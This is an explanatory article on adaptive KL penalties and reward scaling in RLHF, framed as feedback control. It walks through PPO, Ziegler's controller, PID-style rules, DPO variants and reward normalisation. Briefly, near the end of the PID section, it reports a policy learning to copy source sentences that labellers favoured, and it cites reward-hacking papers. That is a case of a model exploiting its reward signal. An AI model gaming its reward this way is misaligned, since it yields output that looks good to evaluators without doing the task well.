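# Adaptive KL Penalties and Reward Scaling in RLHF as Feedback Control

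## The KL penalty and the parts of a feedback loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using human judgements of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict which response people would choose, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and its scores are least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. Most RLHF systems therefore penalise the language model for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of itself. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this penalty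 as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

Many developers choose a fixed β before training. Others measure the divergence during training, raising β when the divergence is above a target and lowering it when the divergence is below. This makes the training system a feedback controller, like a thermostat or a car's cruise control. Control engineers know a good deal about when such loops work and how they fail.

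### One training step

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One task was to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, π, because it assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. A frozen copy of the model from before this training is called the *reference policy*, π_ref.

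A training step starts with a batch of prompts, here excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The policy samples a continuation of 24 tokens for each. The reward model reads prompt and continuation together and returns one number, r(x, y). The training code then subtracts the penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Suppose the policy gives a response ten times the probability that the reference gives it. The log-ratio is log 10, or about 2.3, so at β = 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then changes the policy's weights to make responses with a higher R than expected more likely and the rest less likely, and the changed policy generates the next batch. For these tasks, Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million prompt–response pairs in batches of 1,024, or roughly 2,000 rounds.

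The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations usually spread the penalty across the tokens and apply the reward model's score once, at the end. The average of the summed log-ratio over the policy's own samples is the KL *per sequence*, and dividing it by the number of tokens gives the KL *per token*. Both are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The distinction matters when comparing numbers because 10 nats per sequence is 0.42 nats per token for a 24-token continuation and 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer.

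Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which favours varied output, and it keeps the policy near the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, the labellers judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A single coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty for all these purposes, and the same value may not suit all of them.

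### The objective and its exact optimum

Averaged over responses, the training objective for a given prompt is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

with both expectations over responses that the policy itself samples. The same objective applies when an automatic checker supplies the reward, as in training on mathematics problems with known answers.

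If the policy could be any probability distribution at all, this objective would have an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Multiplying each response's probability under the reference by exp(r/β), then dividing by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to one, gives a new distribution. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*.

The proof is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out in three lines. Write down the divergence from an arbitrary policy π to π*, and substitute the formula for π*:

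KL(π ‖ π*) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r]/β + log Z = log Z − J(π)/β

Rearranging gives J(π) = β [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Here log Z does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. J therefore has a unique maximum at π = π*.

Reward enters this solution only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, because 2E[r] − β KL equals 2(E[r] − (β/2) KL), and the overall factor of 2 doesn't change which policy maximizes the objective. Rescaling rewards during training therefore changes the relative strength of the penalty, even if β stays fixed. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, because dividing by Z cancels it.

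A prompt with only three possible responses makes the arithmetic visible. Let the reference favour the response with the lowest reward:

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| KL to reference, nats per sequence | | 0 | 0.30 | 1.06 |

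At β = 1, response C has weight 0.10 × e², or 0.74. The three weights sum to 2.15, so C has probability 0.74/2.15 = 0.34. At β = 0.5, its weight is 0.10 × e⁴ and its probability rises to two-thirds. Rewards of 0, 2 and 4 at β = 1 would produce exactly the last column.

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the KL by about 3.6. Halving it again, to 0.25, raises the KL to 2.02 nats, which is less than double. No value of β can push the KL past log 10, or 2.30 nats, the divergence of a policy that always answers C. The same proportional change in β can therefore change the KL by very different amounts depending on the current policy, which makes the KL harder to control.

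The value of β is hard to interpret on its own. Dymetman writes that it has "no transparent meaning", and he illustrates this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a developer wants 90% of answers to be correct, the required β is 0.23 when the base model is right 10% of the time, 0.45 when it is right half the time, and infinite when it is already right 90% of the time. By Dymetman's formula, the KL divergences of the three optimal policies are 1.76, 0.37 and 0 nats. It is more natural to choose the desired outcome and work back to β. An adaptive controller does something like this by trial and error, with KL as the chosen outcome.

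Trial and error is necessary because training in practice does not reach π*. PPO and related methods optimise surrogates that approximate the objective, a complication that *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) acknowledges but sets aside. Dymetman adds that a neural network may be unable to represent π*, and that gradient methods may not find even the best policy it can represent. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall on a task with a known reward function, where they could estimate the optimum by sampling. After 2 million continuations, their policies still earned significantly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, though longer training largely closed the gap.

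They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, so they could not compare the runs fairly. This led them to adjust β automatically so that every run would end at the same divergence. They reported no theory of why the penalty should adapt. For the human-judged style tasks, they set targets of 6 nats per sequence for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment.

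### Two divergences that share a name

The KL divergence from the fixed reference measures *total drift*, or how far the policy has moved since reinforcement learning began. A different KL divergence compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, so it measures only *one step*. The phrase "KL penalty" can mean a penalty on either divergence.

The one-step divergence comes from general reinforcement learning. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to reuse each batch of data for several rounds of gradient steps. But data from the old policy is a poor guide to a new policy that behaves very differently, and without a restraint the updates were often destructively large. One remedy they tested was a penalty β KL(π_old ‖ π), with β adapted to keep the divergence of each update near a target. They argued that a single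 fixed β rarely performs well across different problems, or even within one problem, because conditions change as the policy learns. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues gave a different reason for adapting β, and their coefficient controls a different quantity.

Schulman and colleagues also used smaller targets. On simulated robots they tried 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats per action for one update, whereas a target of 6 nats over 24 tokens is 0.25 nats per token for a whole training run. The order of the KL arguments is also reversed, so the one-step version averages over samples from the old policy, while the reference penalty averages over samples from the policy being trained.

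In a single RLHF run, PPO can limit each step, by a penalty or more often by clipping, while the reward includes a penalty for total drift. *OR Else* (2026) says the two comparison policies "serve different purposes", one anchoring the model to its starting point and the other defining the local update. Not all works distinguish between these policies. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025), π_ref may stand for the old policy, the initial fine-tuned model or some other prior. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the penalty against the reference a "trust-region penalty", although "trust region" ordinarily refers to a limit on a single step.

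Confusing them has practical consequences, because small steps add up. In the three-response example, if we train to the optimum at β = 1, make the result the new reference, and train to the optimum at β = 1 again, the second round multiplies every probability by exp(r) again. The final policy is then the one in the last column of the table. Measured from the start of each round, the policy moved 0.30 nats and then 0.24, but it ended 1.06 nats from the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the general rule that k rounds of this kind reach the same optimum as a single round at β/k. This equivalence holds only for the ideal optimum, and in practice how the policy is trained can also matter. In that paper's experiments, resetting the reference and lowering β led to matching reward-model scores, but the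 resets achieved significantly higher true reward.

Even if a controller keeps every step small, total drift can still grow for as long as training lasts. In 2026 some developers have deliberately accepted this. Lambert reports that, in recipes for models that use tools over many turns, they are dropping the penalty against the reference and limiting drift from the sampling policy instead.

### The thermostat and the training run

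Control engineering has a standard vocabulary for systems that correct themselves. Home heating is the usual teaching example, as in Controlguru's *Components of a Control Loop*. The householder picks a temperature, the *setpoint*, and a sensor in the thermostat provides the *measurement*. The *controller* compares the two and determines whether heat is needed. The *actuator*, a furnace, supplies the heat. The house it heats is the *plant*, which University of Illinois lecture slides define as the system under control.

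| Part of the loop | Home heating | RLHF with an adaptive penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 20 °C | Target KL, for example 6 nats per sequence |
| Measurement | Thermometer reading | Average log-ratio on a batch of sampled responses |
| Controller | Thermostat | The rule that changes β |
| Actuator | Furnace | The penalty term, through which β alters the reward |
| Plant | The house | The training step, which turns β into a new policy with a new KL |
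| Disturbance | An open window | A change in the prompts, the reward model or the reward's scale |

The correspondence is good, with a few differences. A larger β lowers the KL, whereas more heat raises the temperature, so β works more like an air conditioner than a heater and has to rise when the KL is too high. A new β changes the optimum π* at once, but the policy takes many gradient steps to reach it, and until then the measured KL mostly reflects earlier values of β. The measured KL is also only an estimate, because it comes from a batch of sampled responses.

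*Loop gain* is the fraction of a deviation in KL that comes back as an opposing change in KL after one full trip round the loop. It depends on both the controller and the plant. Because the optimum depends on r and β only through r/β, the scale of the reward also affects loop gain, so a developer can change the loop's behaviour by rescaling the reward, without changing the controller's code.

### Proportional, integral and derivative action

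A basic thermostat switches the furnace fully on or fully off. Such a controller overreacts to small errors, and the temperature cycles around the setpoint. Most industrial controllers grade their response instead. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give the standard formula, where e is the error (the gap between setpoint and measurement) and u is the controller's output:

u = k_p e + k_i ∫ e dt + k_d de/dt

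*Proportional* action, the first term, responds to the present error. Used alone, it usually leaves a *steady-state error*, a permanent gap between the measurement and the setpoint. If the plant needs a constant push to stay at its setpoint, some error must remain to produce that push, because the push is proportional to the error. In a simulated example from Åström and Murray, the controller is meant to raise the output from 0 to 1. With k_p = 1, the output settles 0.5 short. Raising k_p to 2 and then 5 reduces the shortfall to 0.33 and 0.17, but the output swings more and more before it settles (*oscillation*), and at k_p = 8 the system becomes unstable. An excursion past the setpoint before the output settles is called *overshoot*.

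*Integral* action responds to the accumulated past error and removes the steady-state gap. To prove this, Åström and Murray suppose that the system settles with a constant output u and a constant nonzero error. The integral of that error would grow without limit, so u could not be constant. The error must therefore be zero. The argument also holds for nonlinear plants, which is encouraging for applying it to a language model. However, it assumes that the system settles, and too much integral gain can prevent that.

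*Derivative* action responds to how fast the error is changing, in effect predicting future error by extending its current trend in a straight line. It damps oscillation but amplifies measurement noise. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers on more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% of the controllers used proportional and integral action and only 3.7% added the derivative term. A KL estimate from a batch of samples is also noisy, so caution about derivative action seems reasonable here too.

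Integral action can also cause *windup*. Every actuator has limits, and once a furnace is running at full power, a larger command changes nothing. Calerga's *PID Windup* describes how the feedback loop is effectively broken while the actuator is at its limit, the accumulated error keeps growing, and the controller then holds its extreme setting long after the need has passed, causing a large overshoot. Something similar could happen in RLHF. The policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, so its KL is zero and every early reading falls below a target of 6 nats. Each update can move the policy only so far, whatever the value of β. A rule that accumulates error will keep cutting β while the KL climbs, and when the KL reaches 6 nats, the penalty may be far too weak to stop it there.

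Stability analysis and experiments are needed to determine how much of this happens in practice, including whether the loop brings the KL to its target and keeps it there, and at what gains, delays and noise levels it oscillates or fails. A separate question is whether holding the KL at its target achieves the penalty's purpose. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, which applied a KL penalty with a fixed β throughout training, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The labellers preferred its output to summaries written by people, perhaps because copying is quick to check.

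## How the adaptive coefficient is updated

An adaptive KL penalty needs a rule for updating β from the latest KL measurement. Most published rules multiply the current β by a factor that depends on the error. Because β then reflects every past error, these rules are a form of integral control, even where their designers called them something else.

### Thresholds and fixed factors

The rule in the original PPO paper has two thresholds. After each policy update, the training code measures d, the KL between the old policy and the new one, and sets

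β ← 2β if d > 1.5 × target

β ← β/2 if d < target/1.5

β does not change when d is between the thresholds. With a target of 0.01 nats per action, β doubles when d is above 0.015 and halves when d is below 0.0067. Schulman and colleagues chose the constants 1.5 and 2 heuristically and reported that the algorithm is not very sensitive to them. They also found that the starting value of β hardly matters in practice. Ten doublings multiply β by 1,024, so a few updates correct even a very bad first guess.

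Adapting β gave only a small benefit over a well-chosen fixed value. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the adaptive penalty averaged between 0.68 and 0.74 depending on the target. Fixed values of β from 0.3 to 10 averaged between 0.62 and 0.72. Clipping the policy's probability ratios without a KL penalty reached 0.82, and Schulman and colleagues kept the adaptive penalty mainly as a baseline.

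The widely used reinforcement learning library RLlib has a variant that multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL is more than twice the target and by 0.5 when it is less than half the target. The KL can therefore vary by a factor of 4 without changing β, compared with 2.25 in the original. The steps are also unequal, so one increase followed by one cut leaves β at 75% of its starting value. For β to stay level over a long run, the KL must be above the upper threshold about 1.7 times as often as it is below the lower one.

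### A graded correction with a limit

The rule that most RLHF code follows comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who wanted runs with different random seeds to end at the same KL. In one experiment they trained five seeds of a 124-million-parameter model towards a common target of 8 nats per sequence. Their rule first computes a relative error and clips it, meaning that any value outside the range from −0.2 to 0.2 becomes the nearest end of that range:

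e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β (1 + K e), with K = 0.1

The error is positive when the KL is above the target. Suppose the target is 6 nats per sequence. A measured KL of 6.6 nats gives a relative error of 0.1, and β rises by 1%. A KL of 9 nats gives a relative error of 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At the start of training the KL is zero, so the relative error is −1, which is clipped to −0.2, and β falls by 2%.

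Each update can change β by at most 2%, whatever the KL reading. At that rate, doubling β takes about 35 updates (log 2/log 1.02 = 35.0), and raising it tenfold takes 117. The original PPO rule can double β in a single update. It can change β this quickly because its KL starts again from zero at every policy update, so the next reading shows the full effect of a new β. Ziegler and colleagues instead control the total drift, which responds to a new β only gradually.

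A style task runs for roughly 2,000 updates, so even with a limit of 2% per update, β can change by many orders of magnitude if every error has the same sign. The limit matters when conditions change faster than β can adjust.

### The horizon in library code

Libraries that implement this rule usually replace the constant K with a ratio. In OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*, which cites Ziegler and colleagues, the update is

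β ← β (1 + e × n_steps/horizon)

with the same clip at ±0.2. If n_steps is the number of samples in the batch, β changes by an amount that depends on how much data the policy has generated, however the developer divides that data into batches. At the maximum error, doubling β takes about 3.5 horizons' worth of samples.

The original setting, K = 0.1, corresponds to a horizon of 10,240 for the style tasks, which used batches of 1,024 samples, and 5,120 for the summarisation tasks, which used batches of 512. With a horizon of 10,000 and a batch of 256, the ratio of batch size to horizon is 0.0256, so β can change by at most 0.512% per update. Doubling it takes at least log 2/log 1.00512, or about 136 updates, and a training run of 500 updates could raise it by at most a factor of 13. A developer who copies the horizon from a project with larger batches gets a controller that adjusts β more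 slowly per update and may not correct a poor initial β in a short run.

Neither OpenDILab's class nor PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* sets a default for the starting β, the target or the horizon, so the developer must choose all three. The documentation could lead to mistakes. PyTorch describes the horizon as a factor for "how aggressively we update the coefficient", but a larger horizon makes the updates smaller. OpenDILab describes n_steps as the number of training steps taken. If a developer read that as optimiser steps and passed 1 after each update, with a horizon of 10,000, β would take more than 34,000 updates to double. It would in effect be fixed, and the training code would run without an error message.

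### Why the "proportional" rule is integral

Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a "log-space proportional controller". Taking logarithms shows what this means:

log β_new = log β_old + log(1 + K e) ≈ log β_old + K e

The approximation is close because K e is never larger than 0.02. After T updates,

log β_T ≈ log β_0 + K (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T)

The *change* in log β is proportional to the error, which explains the name. But log β itself is proportional to the sum of all errors so far, which is integral action by the standard definition. A proportional controller would set log β to a fixed baseline plus a multiple of the current error.

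If the KL stays 10% above target for ten updates and then returns exactly to target, a proportional controller raises β while the error lasts and then puts it back to the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues' rule instead multiplies β by 1.01 ten times, leaving it 10.5% higher, and β stays there until the KL falls below target.

The threshold rules are integral controllers in the same sense. The original PPO rule adds log 2 to log β when the KL reading is high, subtracts log 2 when it is low, and otherwise leaves log β unchanged, so log β is a running count of high readings minus low ones, regardless of how large each error was.

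The task needs integral action because nobody knows in advance which β will produce a KL of 6 nats. Åström and Murray's argument that integral action removes the steady-state error also applies to log β. The argument still holds when the error is clipped, because clipping doesn't change the error's sign.

The clip limits how fast log β can change, but not β itself. With a target of 6 nats per sequence, the correction varies with the measured KL only between 4.8 and 7.2 nats, so readings of 7.5 and 60 nats change β by the same factor. This prevents one unusual batch from changing β sharply. Without the clip, a reading of 60 nats would multiply β by 1.9 in one update.

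The clip also partly protects β at the start of training. Suppose the policy needs 100 updates to climb from zero to 4.8 nats. β falls by 2% at each update and ends at 13% of its starting value. Without the clip, the first cuts would be 10% each, and β would fall much further. But the clip also slows the recovery. If the original β was about right, returning to it takes another 102 updates at the maximum increase of 2% per update. This is the windup described in the previous section, and the 2% limit now determines its size.

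The rule balances the *clipped* errors, so when the noise is uneven, the average KL can differ from the target. If nine batches in ten have a KL 2.2% below target and the tenth has a KL of double the target, the clipped errors cancel and β stays level, but the average KL is 8% too high.

### Two different rules called PID

If the usual rule is purely integral, an obvious extension is to add proportional and derivative terms. Two papers do this with rules that look similar when written out but behave quite differently.

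Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trained simulated robots to reach goals while keeping a cost, incurred by touching hazards, below a limit d. The standard approach subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training adjusts until the constraint holds. λ plays the part of β here, and the cost J_C plays the part of the KL. The standard update is

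λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d))

Stooke and colleagues point out that this is integral control, since λ is a running sum of constraint violations. This rule adds errors to the coefficient itself, whereas the RLHF rules add them to its logarithm. If the violation is 1 and K_I is 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 whatever its current value. That doubles a λ of 0.01 but raises a λ of 1 by only 1%. An additive rule can also lower the coefficient to zero and later raise it again, while a multiplicative rule never brings a positive coefficient to zero and can't change one that starts there.

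Their replacement computes three terms from scratch at each iteration:

Δ = J_C − d

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D = max(0, J_C − previous J_C)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Only the integral term I accumulates past errors. The proportional term K_P Δ vanishes when the violation ends. The derivative term acts only while the cost is rising, because D can't be negative, so it resists increases in cost without opposing decreases. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard multiplier. Stooke and colleagues added these terms to damp the oscillations they saw with integral control alone, and smoothed them because their cost estimates were noisy. They also divided the whole training objective by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise make the policy updates too big.

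The max in the second line prevents windup during a long spell below the limit. If a developer used this algorithm in RLHF, the integral term, I, would stay at zero while the KL was below target, and there would be no penalty unless the KL was rising fast enough for the derivative term to outweigh the negative proportional term. The policy would therefore approach the target almost unrestrained, but the integral term would start growing at the first reading above it.

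Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, describes the other form. Pixelis is a model that answers questions about images and videos by calling tools such as cropping and text recognition, and its training holds the per-token KL near 0.15, within a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20. With e as the error, the rule is

I ← clip(I + e, −5, 5)

β ← β [1 + K_p e + K_i I + K_d (e − previous e)]

The default gains are K_p = 0.30, K_i = 0.05 and K_d = 0.10. Zhou normally divides the error by the target, smooths the KL readings with a moving average, and sets K_d to zero for the first 100 steps. A final clip keeps β between 0.001 and 100.

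These are the three textbook terms, but they multiply the old β, so they determine the change in log β. Adding up the changes, for small corrections and ignoring the clips, gives

log β_T ≈ log β_0 + K_p × (sum of e) + K_i × (sum of I) + K_d × (last e − first e)

Each term has moved up by one integration. The "proportional" gain K_p now multiplies the sum of errors, so it is integral action. The "integral" gain K_i multiplies a sum of sums and integrates twice. In the "derivative" term all the intermediate values cancel, leaving the present error minus a constant, which is proportional action. There is no derivative action at all, and switching off K_d during the first 100 steps removes the only proportional term. A true PID controller of log β would need the increments

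change in log β = K_P (e_t − e_{t−1}) + K_I e_t + K_D (e_t − 2e_{t−1} + e_{t−2})

Because of the double integration, β can keep rising after the KL has returned to target or fallen below it. Suppose the per-token KL stays at 0.20 for 15 steps, so that e = 1/3 each time and I reaches its limit of 5. If the KL then returned to target and stayed there, K_i I would remain at 0.25 and β would keep rising by about 25% per step. If the KL instead fell to 0.10, the bottom of the corridor, and stayed there, β would rise for eight more steps, by about two-thirds in total, before it started to fall. The limit on I reduces this problem but does not remove it. Ziegler and colleagues' rule, by contrast, starts to lower β on the first reading below target.

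Zhou writes that the PID rule settles faster and overshoots less than a "pure proportional" update. He presumably means the kind of update that Ziegler and colleagues used, so the comparison is between a single integrator and a combination of a proportional term, single integration and double integration. Gains from the PID literature, or from Stooke and colleagues, don't transfer to his formula term by term.

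### Exponential steps, dead bands and limits

Multiplying by 1 + K e has a small built-in bias. A 2% rise followed by a 2% cut gives 1.02 × 0.98 = 0.9996, so equal and opposite errors leave β slightly lower. Over 1,000 such pairs β would lose a third of its value. In a working loop the feedback would correct this drift, but an exponential update avoids it altogether:

β ← β exp(η e)

Multiplying β by exp(η e) changes log β by exactly η e, so errors of equal size and opposite sign cancel. This factor is also always positive, whereas 1 + K e could be negative with a large gain and an unclipped error.

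*GAC* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an exponential update of this kind, but with a different actuator. It trains on a mixture of reinforcement learning and imitation of expert answers, and its controller shifts the mixture towards imitation when the KL is too high. The update rule includes a *dead band*, a range of errors that produces no correction, which covers KL values within 10% of the target. Outside the band, the gain is 0.2 when the KL is too high and 0.3 when it is too low. Unequal gains make some sense because the relative error can't go below −1 but has no upper limit. A KL of half the target gives an error of −0.5 and a KL of twice the target gives +1, so the gains produce steps of −0.15 and +0.20, which are closer in size than the errors.

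A dead band stops sampling noise from constantly changing the coefficient, but it makes control less precise because the KL can settle anywhere inside the band. With a 10% band around a target of 6 nats per sequence, that range is 5.4 to 6.6 nats. The gap between the two PPO thresholds is also a dead band, running from 33% below the target to 50% above it.

Many implementations also give β a floor and a ceiling. *PowerGenie* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which used PPO to train a model to design power-converter circuits, started β at 0.01 and kept it between 0.0001 and 10. Such limits help against windup when β is itself the running total, because accumulation stops once β reaches the floor and the first error in the other direction starts to raise it. In Zhou's rule, the separate total I can keep growing while β is at a limit, so that total needs its own limit. The range for β also has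 to be wide enough, because if the KL is still below target with β at its floor, the controller cannot raise the KL any further.

β would need 228 consecutive cuts of 2% to fall from 0.01 to Gao and colleagues' floor. Limits this wide guard against extreme failures but have little effect on an ordinary run. *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) sets a much tighter range, from 0.05 to 2.0, and starts β at 0.1. Its update rule combines an exponential step (η = 0.01), a 10% dead band and a moving average of the KL.

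The next table gives the factor by which one update multiplies β under five of these rules, for different ratios of KL to target. For Chai's rule, the ratio uses the smoothed KL.

| Rule | KL = 0 | 0.6 × target | On target | 1.15 × target | 1.6 × target | 3 × target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| RLlib | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.015 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
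| Same rule, 256 samples, horizon 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Chai | 0.990 | 0.996 | 1 | 1.002 | 1.006 | 1.020 |

The same measured KL can produce changes in β that differ by two orders of magnitude, depending on the rule. When KL is 1.6 times the target, one rule doubles β, another raises it by half a percent, and a third leaves it unchanged.

### A coefficient with two speeds

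Chai's controller, DualLoop-DPO, adds a second loop to the one in the table. It works with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. DPO's loss comes from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, so it also has a β. For each pair the loss is −log σ(βM), where σ is the logistic function and M measures how much more the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference policy does.

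The slow loop adjusts a baseline β_base towards a target KL of 0.04, which Chai does not identify as per token or per sequence. The fast loop then sets the value that training actually uses:

β = β_base (1 + 4H)

where H is the entropy of the current batch, a measure of the model's uncertainty. An H of 0.5 triples β for that batch, and the increase disappears with the next batch if its entropy is low. The fast loop therefore has no memory. It also doesn't use the KL, so with respect to the KL it is not feedback at all. A control engineer would call it *gain scheduling*, or adjustment according to a measured condition.

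The slow loop has little time to change the baseline. Chai trained for 120 steps, and at η = 0.01 the baseline could reach its ceiling of 2.0 only if the KL averaged about 3.5 times the target over the run. The fast loop can change β more in a single batch than the slow loop is likely to in the whole run.

The two loops also rely on opposite effects of β. The fast loop raises β on uncertain batches because a larger β strengthens the gradient, and Chai warns that a high β "amplifies all gradients" and causes drift from the reference. But the slow loop raises β when the KL is too high, to reduce drift. Both effects can occur, because the size of the gradient is proportional to β σ(−βM), which increases with β while βM is below about 1.28 and decreases after that. M is zero at the start of training, so in the early steps a larger β pushes the policy away from the reference faster. If that effect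 dominates, the slow loop has the wrong sign, and its response to a high KL raises the KL further. A run of 120 steps may spend much of its time in this early phase.

Chai tested DualLoop-DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using about 300 preference pairs and one random seed. Two language models judged answers to 200 held-out prompts. They preferred DualLoop-DPO to the untrained model in 87.0% of comparisons, to DPO with a fixed β in 86.3%, and to DPO with a preset β schedule in 86.0%. The judges disagreed about its margin over two other methods that adapt β. GPT-4o-mini preferred DualLoop-DPO in about 91% of these comparisons and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 64%. On a set of safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO beat the other DPO versions but won only 30.5% of comparisons with the untrained model.

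The main figures don't fit together well. In an earlier test on 50 prompts, the fixed-β model beat the untrained model 92% of the time with one judge and 84% with the other. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each competitor has a single strength that determines all its win rates. Under that model, a method that wins 86% against the fixed-β version should win about 98% against the untrained model, but Chai reports 87%. The different prompts may explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that the judges were responding to features of style that don't form a single scale of quality. The published confidence intervals, of about three points either way, are calculated as if the two judges' verdicts on the same answers were independent. They also can't include variation between training runs, because there was only one run.

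Chai also removed parts of the controller one at a time. Removing the moving average lowered the win rate from 86% to 78%, and removing either the fast loop or the limits on β lowered it to 80%. Removing the dead band made almost no difference. None of these tests removed the slow loop as a whole, and Chai reports win rates but no KL values, so the experiment can't show whether the slow loop brought the KL to its target.

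## Reward normalisation and clipping as changes of gain

An adaptive controller changes β, but the optimum depends on the ratio r/β, and training code often changes r as well. It may subtract a mean from the rewards, divide them by a standard deviation, or clip extreme scores. Developers usually add these steps to keep training numerically stable, but the steps also change the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. Some of them depend on the policy's own results and so form a second feedback loop, which has no target.

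Subtracting a mean from the reward leaves the optimum unchanged, but dividing the reward by a number s has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by s, so βs is the *effective coefficient*. The common operations differ in where s comes from.

| Operation | What sets the scale | Does the policy's behaviour change the scale? | Effective coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off reward normalisation | Scores from before training | No | Constant |
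| Division by a running standard deviation | Scores from training so far | Yes, gradually | Follows the spread of the scores |
| Per-batch or per-group advantage normalisation | The current batch, or the answers to one prompt | Yes, at every update | Follows the current spread, if the penalty is outside the division |
| Clipping or squashing with fixed limits | Each response's own score | No, but the policy moves along a fixed curve | Rises as scores approach the limit |

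### Fixed and running scales

For one-off normalisation, the developer scores a sample of responses from the reference policy and uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to normalise rewards throughout the run. If the standard deviation is 2.5, a β of 0.1 on the normalised reward is equivalent to 0.25 on the raw reward. A given β therefore has roughly the same effect with different reward models. This adds no feedback, so the standard deviation of the normalised rewards can drift from 1 as the policy changes.

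A running standard deviation changes as the policy changes. In the three-response example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the standard deviation is 0.67 under the reference policy. It is 0.79 at the optimum for β = 1, 0.62 for β = 0.5 and 0.24 for β = 0.25. As a policy improves along this path, running normalisation first makes the penalty slightly stronger and then much weaker. By the end, the effective coefficient is about a third of its starting value, even though β is fixed.

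The speed of this response depends on how much history the standard deviation covers. An average over the whole run reacts more slowly with every batch, while a moving average over recent batches keeps a constant lag.

### Whether the penalty is inside the division

Let k be the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for a response. Training code can subtract the penalty before or after dividing by s:

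Penalty inside: (r − βk)/s = r/s − (β/s)k

Penalty outside: r/s − βk

Subtracting the KL penalty before dividing by s rescales both terms and leaves r/β unchanged. Only the size of the update changes, and optimisers such as Adam cancel much of that change because they divide by a running measure of the gradient's size. If the penalty is subtracted after the division, only the reward is rescaled, and the effective KL coefficient becomes sβ. With s = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the effective coefficient is then 0.005 instead of 0.05.

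The PPO code for *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first transforms the reward model's score, which changes r/β. It then subtracts the KL penalty token by token and computes *advantages*, which measure how much better each token turned out than expected. Finally, it normalises the advantages across the batch, which does not change r/β.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training on problems with checkable answers, normally keeps the penalty outside. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response i the advantage

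A_i = (r_i − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Because the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, each prompt has its own effective KL coefficient, which changes whenever the policy's success on that prompt changes.

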